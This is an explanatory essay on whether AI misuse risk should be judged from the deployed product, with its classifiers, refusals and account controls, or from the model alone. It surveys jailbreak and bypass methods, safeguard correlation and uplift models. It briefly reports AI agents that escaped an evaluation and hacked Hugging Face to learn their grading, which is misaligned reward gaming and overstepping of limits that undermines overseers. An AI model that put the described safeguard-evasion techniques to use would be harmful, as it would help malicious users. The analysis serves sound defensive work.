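# Judging AI misuse risk by the deployed product instead of the model alone

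## What is the difference between judging the model and judging the product?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that made it. Governments and developers worry most about severe cases, such as someone getting help with a biological or chemical weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. Before releasing a new AI, a company has to estimate how likely such misuse is, and the estimate depends on whether it judges the model or the product. To judge the model, the company examines the trained network alone and asks what a malicious person could do with it if it answered every request. Judging the product means asking how much harmful help that person could get from the service customers use, with its refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules in place.

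The *model* is the trained network. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the network produces useful output, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Customers usually use a *deployed product*, which is the model together with everything the company has built around it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make the same distinction but call the product a "system". Their example is GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

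Some of these additions make the product more capable than the bare model, and so potentially more dangerous. Examples are web access and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan ahead and act on the world in many steps. Judging the product is therefore not always more lenient than judging the model alone. Other additions are *safeguards*, measures that make it harder to get harmful help.

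*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, whereas in misalignment the AI itself causes harm by knowingly acting against its developer's intent. The safeguards therefore differ, and the argument for judging the product concerns the risk from users.

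### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a person with some laboratory training wants help growing a dangerous pathogen. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical product with the kinds of safeguards they expect leading companies to use. We can follow the person's request through that product.

The product first requires proof of identity, for instance through login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. This check reveals little about what the person intends, but it helps later because someone who loses an account cannot easily open another.

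The person then types the request, and a *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers, examines it before the model does. In this design, the classifier rejects harmful requests at once and logs the incident. A classifier can also reroute requests, as when Anthropic passes some flagged requests to a less capable model and tells the user. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, and others are models trained for this one task. Linear probes, the classifiers that take the least compute, look for warning patterns in the main model's internal computations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, warns that users can get past the instructed language models by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

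If the request reaches the model, the model will normally decline because of refusal training, in which the developer shows it examples of proper refusals and rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. An input that gets the model to help anyway is a *jailbreak*. Bengio and colleagues list several that researchers have used, such as putting the request in Morse code or in a language that is scarce in the training data. Many leading models now resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones. The most useful kind to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request.

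Refusal training is hard to classify as part of the model or part of the product. It changes the weights, so it is physically part of the model, but it counts as a safeguard because it changes how the model responds without reducing its underlying ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. When developers filter training data, they remove hazardous material beforehand in the hope that the model never acquires the ability. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the research institute GovAI, classifies both as model-level interventions. An assessment of how a release could be misused should treat them separately, because successful filtering reduces what the model can do, while refusal training reduces only what a user is likely to get from it.

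If the model complies, a second classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the person sees it. This catches some cases that the first classifier could not, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Some classifiers run while the model is still writing and cut the answer off partway.

All of this takes seconds. Reviewing the account takes longer, but it can reveal patterns that no single message shows. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. In the product that Clymer and colleagues imagine, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the record is bad enough, a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities.

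Safeguards also become less effective as attackers learn. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore includes maintenance safeguards alongside those that control who has access and those that limit what users with access can obtain. The hypothetical developer in the safety case pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and retrains both the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on any newly discovered jailbreaks.

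*Layered safeguards* are arranged so that a harmful request must get past all of them. A weakness in one layer matters less if the next layer doesn't share it. The more often a single trick defeats several layers at once, the less the layers reduce the risk.

### Capability thresholds and the unsafeguarded version

Safeguards take computing power, and a cautious product turns away people with legitimate questions about medicine or computer security. Companies therefore reserve the heaviest safeguards for models that could do serious damage. To decide when a model has reached that point, they use a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers extra safeguards.

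OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how specific such a level can be. It covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

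OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then, the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

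To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers test an *unsafeguarded version*, which is the same model with refusals and filters removed. If they tested the finished product and it failed to help with a weapon, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and refused to share it. The two cases call for different responses, because in the second only the refusal prevents the model from helping. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolding available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

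Testers also need the unsafeguarded version as a baseline for measuring how much help the safeguards withhold. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers who attack the finished product grade each answer they extract on a scale from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unsafeguarded version would have given.

### Two ways to conclude that a release is safe

After testing, a developer can defend a release by arguing either that the model cannot give dangerous help, or that it could but the product will not give enough of it to matter. Shah and colleagues treat both arguments as types of *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They call the first an inability case and base it on capability tests. The second rests on stress tests, in which testers try to misuse the product and record how hard it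 is.

For years, developers could justify deploying a model by arguing that it was unable to help with serious harm. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards, but that this was about to change. It changed within months. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could give such help, but without evidence to rule it out, they had to rely on the safeguards for safety.

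The two arguments also differ in how long they hold. If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, jailbreaking it or stealing its weights won't provide that ability. The safeguards argument holds only while the company maintains the safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim in their safety case that the safeguards will stay in place and stay effective for as long as the product is offered. But the inability argument rests on tests that may have missed something, and better scaffolding can bring out abilities that nobody saw on release day.

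Others hold that only a conclusion about the model's capability can withstand determined users. They can cite Bengio and colleagues' finding that developers still cannot fully prevent their products from giving even overtly criminal instructions. They can also cite company tests of models released up to July 2025, in which attackers who inserted malicious instructions into a model's input succeeded about half the time when allowed ten tries.

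### Uplift, marginal risk and residual risk

Both sides need to measure how much an AI adds to a danger that already existed. *Uplift* is the increase in a malicious person's chance of success that comes from using the AI. In an invented example, if 10 out of 1,000 novices would succeed in making a weapon with books and the internet, and 60 would succeed with the unsafeguarded version of a new model, the uplift is five percentage points. Researchers try to measure something like this with uplift studies, in which they give one group the AI and another group only the internet, then compare how well each does on a related but harmless task.

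*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Suppose a rival company's model is already available without safeguards, and 50 of the 1,000 would succeed using it. Releasing the new model, also without safeguards, raises that number to 60. The uplift is still 50 in 1,000, but the marginal risk is only 10 in 1,000.

*Residual risk* is what remains once safeguards are counted. Take the rival's model away again, and suppose the company releases the new model inside a well-defended product. Most of the novices give up or lose their accounts, a few find a way through, and 14 succeed in place of the original 10. The product still causes four successes in 1,000, and those four are the residual risk. (Strictly, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a full estimate would also weigh how much damage each success does.)

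Much of the disagreement about particular releases comes from differences in which of these quantities people mean and which baseline they use. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so it doesn't change when other companies release powerful models. A new model can far exceed that threshold and still add little marginal risk if equally helpful models are already widely available. Clymer and colleagues use the world in which the company does not release its product as their baseline. They subtract the risk in that world from the risk with the safeguarded product on sale, so their result is both residual and marginal.

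### One model, several products

Because safeguards are part of the product, a company can offer the same model weights in several products with different risks. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which is open to the public behind classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those classifiers removed for vetted users. Giving vetted users a less restricted version is called *trusted access*. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers working on vaccines, who get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. A capability test on the shared model gives the same result for both Claude products, but their risks differ because of who can log in, what each product will answer, and how closely the company monitors use.

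Small changes to a product can matter for the same reason. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in how the company offers an existing model can require a new assessment, even though the model is no more capable than before. The framework's examples include letting customers train the model further on their own data and publishing its weights. Anyone can download a model with published weights, called an *open-weight model*, and run it without the developer's account checks, classifiers or logs. The model still refuses some requests, but a user with modest technical skill can train the refusals away. That user can then get close to what the unsafeguarded version can give, so judging the product is nearly the same as judging the model.

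## Why would harm depend on what users can extract?

When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, the case for judging the product rests on a short argument about how misuse leads to harm. In outline, this *extraction argument* runs:

1. An AI contributes to deliberate harm only if some person obtains help from it.
2. People can obtain that help only through the deployed product.
3. The product's safeguards change how much help people obtain, and what it costs them in time, money, skill and risk of getting caught.
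4. So the risk of misuse depends on the product, and two products built on one model can carry different risks.

Misuse is someone's deliberate use of an AI to do harm, so almost by definition, an AI's abilities contribute to misuse only when someone gets help from them. But an AI can also cause harm without anyone asking it to. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are models carrying out long tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Banning users' accounts would not have prevented this, because no malicious user was behind it.

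People may be able to reach a model only through the product, but that can change overnight if the developer publishes the weights or if someone steals a copy, which the developer may not know about.

How well safeguards work is also a factual question, and only testing can settle it. The effort needed to get around them matters as much as the amount of help a user can then get. If an expert needs two weeks to find a jailbreak, the safeguards still stop everyone who would have given up after an evening. But if the expert posts the jailbreak online, the next hundred people can use it without that effort until the company notices and fixes it. A developer who says that its product is hard to break therefore has to specify which users it is hard for.

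Even if all three premises hold, they support only a limited conclusion. The model still limits what users can extract, because a product cannot pass on knowledge or skill that neither the model nor its tools have. The premises also don't show that the risk is low, since a dangerous model in a badly defended product is still dangerous. And obtaining help is only one step towards harm. Someone with a good laboratory protocol still needs a laboratory, and how hard it is to get one depends on factors outside the product.

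### Missing context

People often confuse the extraction argument with another that has a similar slogan. Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this other argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). They claim that safety depends on the circumstances in which someone uses an AI, which the model usually has no information about. An adversary can ask for one harmless-looking piece of a plan without revealing the rest, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would still be open to misuse.

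Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might remind its recipient of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The text is that of an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

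They say much the same about pathogens, arguing that information on how to create one is readily available on the internet and that the hard parts are the later steps of obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions along the way concern synthetic biology in general. So to be sure that a model could not help a bioterrorist, its developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

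Narayanan and Kapoor's third case is disinformation. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, which is improbable, a propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading framing by hand. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

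The phishing example is harder to answer than the pathogen example, because a criminal and a salesman could make the same request. The pathogen example has become weaker over time. The fact that the information is already on the internet offers little reassurance now that developers can no longer rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. The example also requires being *sure* that the model gives no assistance, which is a very high standard. A developer who only wants to reduce the assistance can refuse questions specific to weapons and answer general ones. A determined attacker will still learn something from the general answers, but less than the model could have taught them.

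Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule. Some material is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a model can refuse to produce it without any information about the user. They say the same of memorised copyrighted text. They also initially listed sexual images of real people made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person in the picture has consented, so to refuse the abusive requests it must refuse all requests for intimate images. Many developers accept this tradeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it worthwhile.

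The correction is more useful than the original list because it shows that a developer without the missing context can still refuse a whole category of requests if legitimate users lose little by it. Refusing to write emails would ruin the product, but refusing to explain how to make a virus spread more easily between people inconveniences only a few specialists, whom the developer can serve another way. So the context argument is strongest against safeguards for harmful requests that look like very common harmless ones.

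For the many cases where refusal has too many drawbacks, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, these include email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also want developers to stop using red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, to determine whether a model can be misused, because in their view any model can be. They would use it instead for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using a model to run a whole cyberattack, from the first email to the stolen files. They want outsiders to do this work, because a developer that discovered such an ability might be unable to remove it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

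### Marginal risk in practice

If the main defences are outside the model, it may matter less whether a company releases a model openly or keeps it behind a product. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this inference cautiously and say that the comparison needs evidence for each kind of misuse. For a method, they point to a framework they had just published with colleagues. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models and illustrates them with an example from computer security, the automated search for software flaws.

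- The analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
- Next comes the risk that already exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks.
- The analyst then lists existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws.
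- Against that background, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open-weight models.
- The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models were already helping to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
- Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. In this case the analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

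They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low. For sexual images made without consent, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion. Image-editing software had made such pictures possible for years, but with an open-weight model, people needed little skill to produce images of a specific person. The models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, users could easily remove the guardrails, and there were already victims. A company that offers an image generator only as a product can at least enforce a refusal.

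Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the danger to society, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

The finding about software flaws depended on its stated assumptions, which are now in doubt. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan called cyberattacks by AI agents an urgent risk and admitted that they had underestimated how quickly abilities in this field could improve. They are not certain that attackers will gain the advantage, but they think it plausible enough to justify urgent action. A finding of low marginal risk applies to a particular year, so analysts have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

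Under the framework, an analyst who relies on the extraction argument can compare an open release with a closed product instead of with the world as it is, but must then examine how good the product's safeguards are. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safer in itself, and cite research showing how fallible such safeguards can be. They also acknowledge that their method cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the risk against the benefits, and it covers only the dangers that someone has already thought of.

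### What a filter misses and an account record may show

The context argument and the extraction argument are both reasons to look beyond the model alone. In the extraction argument, the developer's safeguards make the product less dangerous than the model. But the context argument is a reason to doubt that safeguards can reduce the danger of some kinds of misuse.

Someone who wants a phishing email can ask a product with layered safeguards for a polite reminder about a deadline. The input classifier allows the request, the model writes the email, and the output classifier lets it through. No safeguard has malfunctioned and nobody has used a jailbreak, because the email breaks no rule. Adding more filters that read only the text of the conversation does not help, because they have the same information as the model. For this sort of misuse, the person can extract nearly as much from the product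 as from the model alone.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes this difficulty as a dilemma for any safeguard that looks only at content. The same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, so wherever the developer sets the limit, the product will turn away some legitimate users and serve some adversaries. Some systems try to consider context, but they usually infer it from the conversation, where an attacker can falsely write "I work in a vaccine laboratory." The paper proposes getting context from sources that are harder to fake, such as proof that the user belongs to an institution or identity checks like those banks run on customers.

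This remedy depends on the product, because a company that runs a service can know who its users are and what they asked for last week, which the model's weights don't contain. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point. They consider it far easier to find malicious users afterwards, from an account's full history, than to build safety into a model. If a disinformation campaign appears on social media, an analyst can search for the account used to write it. The prospect of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. When they wrote, though, outsiders had almost no evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

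Monitoring after the fact also works better for some harms than for others. Banning a phishing gang after its first hundred emails prevents most of the damage the gang would have done. If someone has used the product to make a pathogen that spreads between people, finding the account may help the police, but it does not contain the pathogen. Safeguards against such harms have to work before the person gets the answer, so they must recognise the request as dangerous from its content or from what the company knows about the user.

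The extraction argument is therefore strongest where dangerous output is easy to recognize and few legitimate users need it, as with instructions specific to a weapon. It is weak for fraud and propaganda, where the useful output is ordinary writing. Much of computer security falls in between. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observe that someone who uses a closed model to search for software flaws may be defending the software or preparing to attack it, and the developer has to work out which.

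### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made important points and some mistakes. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting in which people use it. He thought finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and he considered blanket statements that rule out either approach unhelpful.

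The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that aligning models was not useless, and their exceptions are cases where training the model to refuse is the right measure. O'Keefe's thesis is about where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is about where one can determine whether an AI is safe. A developer could accept both. It might remove hazardous biology papers from the training data because that is the easiest place to act, and still be unable to tell from the model alone how much harm a release would lead to.

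A later paper, *Position* (2026), develops the idea of intervening in several places. It argues for treating capability control as a goal separate from alignment. Capability control here means hard limits on what an AI will do, even when someone is actively trying to get round them. The paper recommends combining limits imposed through the training data, the weights and the guardrails around the deployed model, because each fails in its own way when used alone. Its list of open problems includes the dual-use nature of knowledge, a more general form of the phishing problem. Another is that a model may combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful ability, so removing the obviously dangerous material is not enough.

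### The engineer's version

Engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices have long assessed safety in context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety and contrast it with the upstream safety work of AI developers, who mostly test what a model can do without reference to any particular use. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may behave unpredictably, so the engineers limit how much force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. An engineer could not tell which control the robot needed without knowing where it would be used.

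Some engineering standards allow a component to be assessed apart from its use. In the authors' experience, this makes the work harder because the engineer must consider every way someone might use the component. They give the example of an electric car motor, which could drive one wheel or a whole axle, alone or with other motors. A general-purpose AI has far more possible uses than a motor.

Traditional safety analysis looks for failures, such as a valve that sticks. As machines have become more autonomous, engineers have also had to consider the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether a system is safe when everything works as designed. A product that writes a courteous email for a criminal to use in phishing is working as designed, so a developer who counts only jailbreaks will miss the problem.

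McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates in the two fields. In traditional safety work, the target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while tests of AI models have reported jailbreaks succeeding in tens of percent of attempts. They say this looks very far from acceptable, but add that acceptability depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out. The comparison is also loose. It makes AI look worse than it is because most jailbreaks lead to no injury, but it also leaves out a risk that mechanical failures don't pose, since attackers deliberately search for weak points and return to them.

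Layered safeguards can have common mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. If a developer builds a classifier by adapting the model it is meant to guard, both may have the same limitations. Even two different models are likely to share some limitations if they learned from the same data.

This tradition only partly supports the extraction argument. An engineer's safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment, but a general-purpose chatbot open to anyone has no defined environment. Judging the product takes into account who has access and what the safeguards do, but it leaves out much of the context an engineer would want. Capability tests have limited power to predict risk, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) attributes partly to the scale of deployment and to how AI interacts with users and society. It proposes also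 assessing how vulnerable or resilient a country is to advanced AI. On that view, the same product could be riskier in one country than in another.

### Defences that work whatever model the attacker uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in defences outside the model has since grown into a broader programme. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society cannot depend on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They therefore want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and describe resilience as the most neglected component.

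Earlier that year, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan defined resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In computer security, this would include using AI to search for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, which cannot afford the protection that technology companies have. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. A firm that refuses to ship a dangerous sequence stops the buyer regardless of which AI, if any, the buyer consulted.

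By comparison, they consider restrictions on access brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. They estimate that open-weight models trail the most capable closed models by months, and conclude that restricting access can help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. This limits how long the extraction argument stays useful. Even if a company's product remains as hard to misuse as it was at release, its safeguards will prevent little harm once people can get equally good help elsewhere.

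Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies, and they judge the US government's record on such work to be poor. A company can add a classifier to its product without waiting for those agencies and bodies. Until hospitals have better security and DNA suppliers screen orders more thoroughly, product safeguards have to prevent more of the harm.

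If a developer controls all access to its model and its safeguards reduce the help people get, a capability test is not enough to determine whether a release is too dangerous. A result above the threshold shows how much help the safeguards must withhold and how bad the consequences could be if they failed. To estimate the risk, the developer also has to find out how much help attackers of varying skill and patience can get from the product, and how much they could already get elsewhere.

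## How much can layered safeguards lower the risk?

Suppose a product has three safeguards, and each stops 90% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so 10% of harmful requests get past the first, 1% get past the first two, and 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, get past all three.

Multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates underestimates how many harmful requests get through if a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. This is often the case, because wording that fools one classifier tends to fool similar ones. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests when tested alone, but the second and third each miss half of those that reach them. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% get through, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. A developer who only tests them one at a time can't tell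 which of these rates its product has.

### How often safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate two extremes for ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the protections fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai write about aligning AI, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a protection that fails in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if it is less reliable on its own. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the same idea in nuclear plants, where operators may buy safety equipment from different manufacturers in case one design has an undiscovered fault.

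Real safeguards fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that examine the same request. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When each misses 10%, a correlation of 0 gives 1% and a correlation of 1 gives 10%. A correlation of about 0.44 gives 5%, which means that the second safeguard misses half of what got past the first.

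Developers recommend layers far more often than they measure them (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but some measurements now exist. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a company's database, on 560 actions they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The second judge therefore missed about half of what the first had missed, as in the invented example above. Pairing one judge with a list of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The list alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts.

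A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When Yang extended the list with patterns for cloud computing, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught nothing more of what a group of three judges had let through. These results don't cover attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Even with no attacker involved, the list missed more than half of one unfamiliar set of cases.

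Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around two small open-weight models. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, blocked so much that the effects of the others were hard to see, so they also tested the other six without it. On the main model, results from attacking each of the six separately suggested that 47.3% of harmful requests would get past all of them. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57.3% got through. The best of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only about seven points, while making the product refuse more harmless requests. These percentages don't carry over to commercial products, which have stronger safeguards. But on both models, testing the safeguards separately made the combination look more effective than it was.

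The classifier's own miss rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. It let through 3% of requests when the attacker recombined stock sentences and 19% when another AI rewrote the requests, even though the AI made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A miss rate measured against one kind of attacker therefore may not hold for another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that much of the correlation came from the requests. Some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever safeguards surround the model, so any two safeguards will tend to fail on those requests. Using a different kind of classifier would not remove that part of the correlation, but making the model refuse those requests more reliably might.

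Combining safeguards with different designs can still help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compared a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal computations, with classifiers that are separate language models. The probe's errors and a classifier's errors were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers, even though all of them had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

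### Why the number of tries matters

An attacker can retry, so the risk depends on the number of tries as well as the safeguards' failure rate. If each try independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who can make 1,000 tries succeeds at least once 63% of the time, while one who loses the account after 20 tries succeeds only 2% of the time. Bans and identity checks lower the risk by limiting the number of tries, even though they don't make any single try less likely to succeed.

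Limits on repeated attempts help less when the filters miss more. If each try has a 2.5% chance of success, someone who gets 20 tries will succeed at least once about 40% of the time. These limits also restrict individuals more than crowds. If 1,000 people each get 20 tries with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per try, it is almost certain that somebody will succeed, and that person can post the method online.

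Real attempts to get past safeguards are not independent. An attacker learns from refusals and may eventually find a universal jailbreak. One success is also rarely enough for a project that takes months, because the attacker needs answers to many questions. For these projects, it is more useful to know how much time the safeguards add overall, and how many attackers would spend that time, than to know the odds of a single success.

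### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues built their uplift model around time. It covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. The model uses these quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money for example.
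- *T* is the time a person is willing to invest, which varies from person to person. The function f_T(t) describes how common each length of time *t* is.
- p_none(t) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds if the company doesn't release the product.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with the unsafeguarded version of the model.
- p_post(t) is the same chance with the safeguarded product.
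- *r* is the number of harmful requests the person has got answered so far.
- *Q* is the number of such requests a novice would get through per day, or per month, with the unsafeguarded version.
- *E(r)* is the total time the person must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.

Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, f_T and p_none. They use capability tests to estimate p_pre and *Q*. People who attack the product on the developer's behalf supply E(r).

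For each scenario, the model averages the chance of success over everyone who might make an attempt, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage each success does. With the safeguarded product, the yearly risk is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral computes that average by multiplying the chance of success at each possible length of time by how common that length is, then adding up the results. The risk without the product, R_none, is the same integral with p_none in place of p_post. The uplift from releasing the product is R_post − R_none.

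(The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, the curve for the unsafeguarded version. This appears to be a slip. Taken literally, it would subtract the risk from an unprotected model, so almost any safeguard would make the release look safer than no release. The paper defines p_none for this purpose and the formula needs it.)

It remains to find p_post, which nobody can observe directly. The paper derives it from the other curves:

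p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

On the right, r/Q is the time a novice needs to make *r* requests when nothing gets in the way. On the left is that same time plus the time spent evading safeguards. The equation says that a person who has obtained the same answers has the same chance of success, but with safeguards it takes longer to reach that point. Suppose a novice handles five requests a day with the unsafeguarded version and has 150 answers after 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 150 requests takes another 30 days, the chance of success after 60 days with the product equals the chance after 30 days without safeguards. (E(r) varies between attackers, so a full calculation averages over the possible values.)

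How E(r) grows can matter as much as its size. E(r) keeps growing and slows the whole project if every request needs a new jailbreak, but it jumps once and then stays nearly flat if the attacker finds a universal one. Cunningham and colleagues report that people testing an older Anthropic system found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours' work. That would be a small delay in a year-long project if a novice could match those testers and the jailbreak kept working. No one found a universal jailbreak in the paper's newest system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing.

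### An invented example

These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose 100 people a year attempt to make a weapon: 60 work on it for one month, 30 for three months, and 10 for a year. The safeguards double the time needed to reach any point, so someone who works for three months with the product gets as far as they would have in six weeks without the safeguards.

| Time invested | Share of people | Success without the AI | Success with the unsafeguarded version | Success with the safeguarded product |
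|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.13** | **1.4** | **0.6** |

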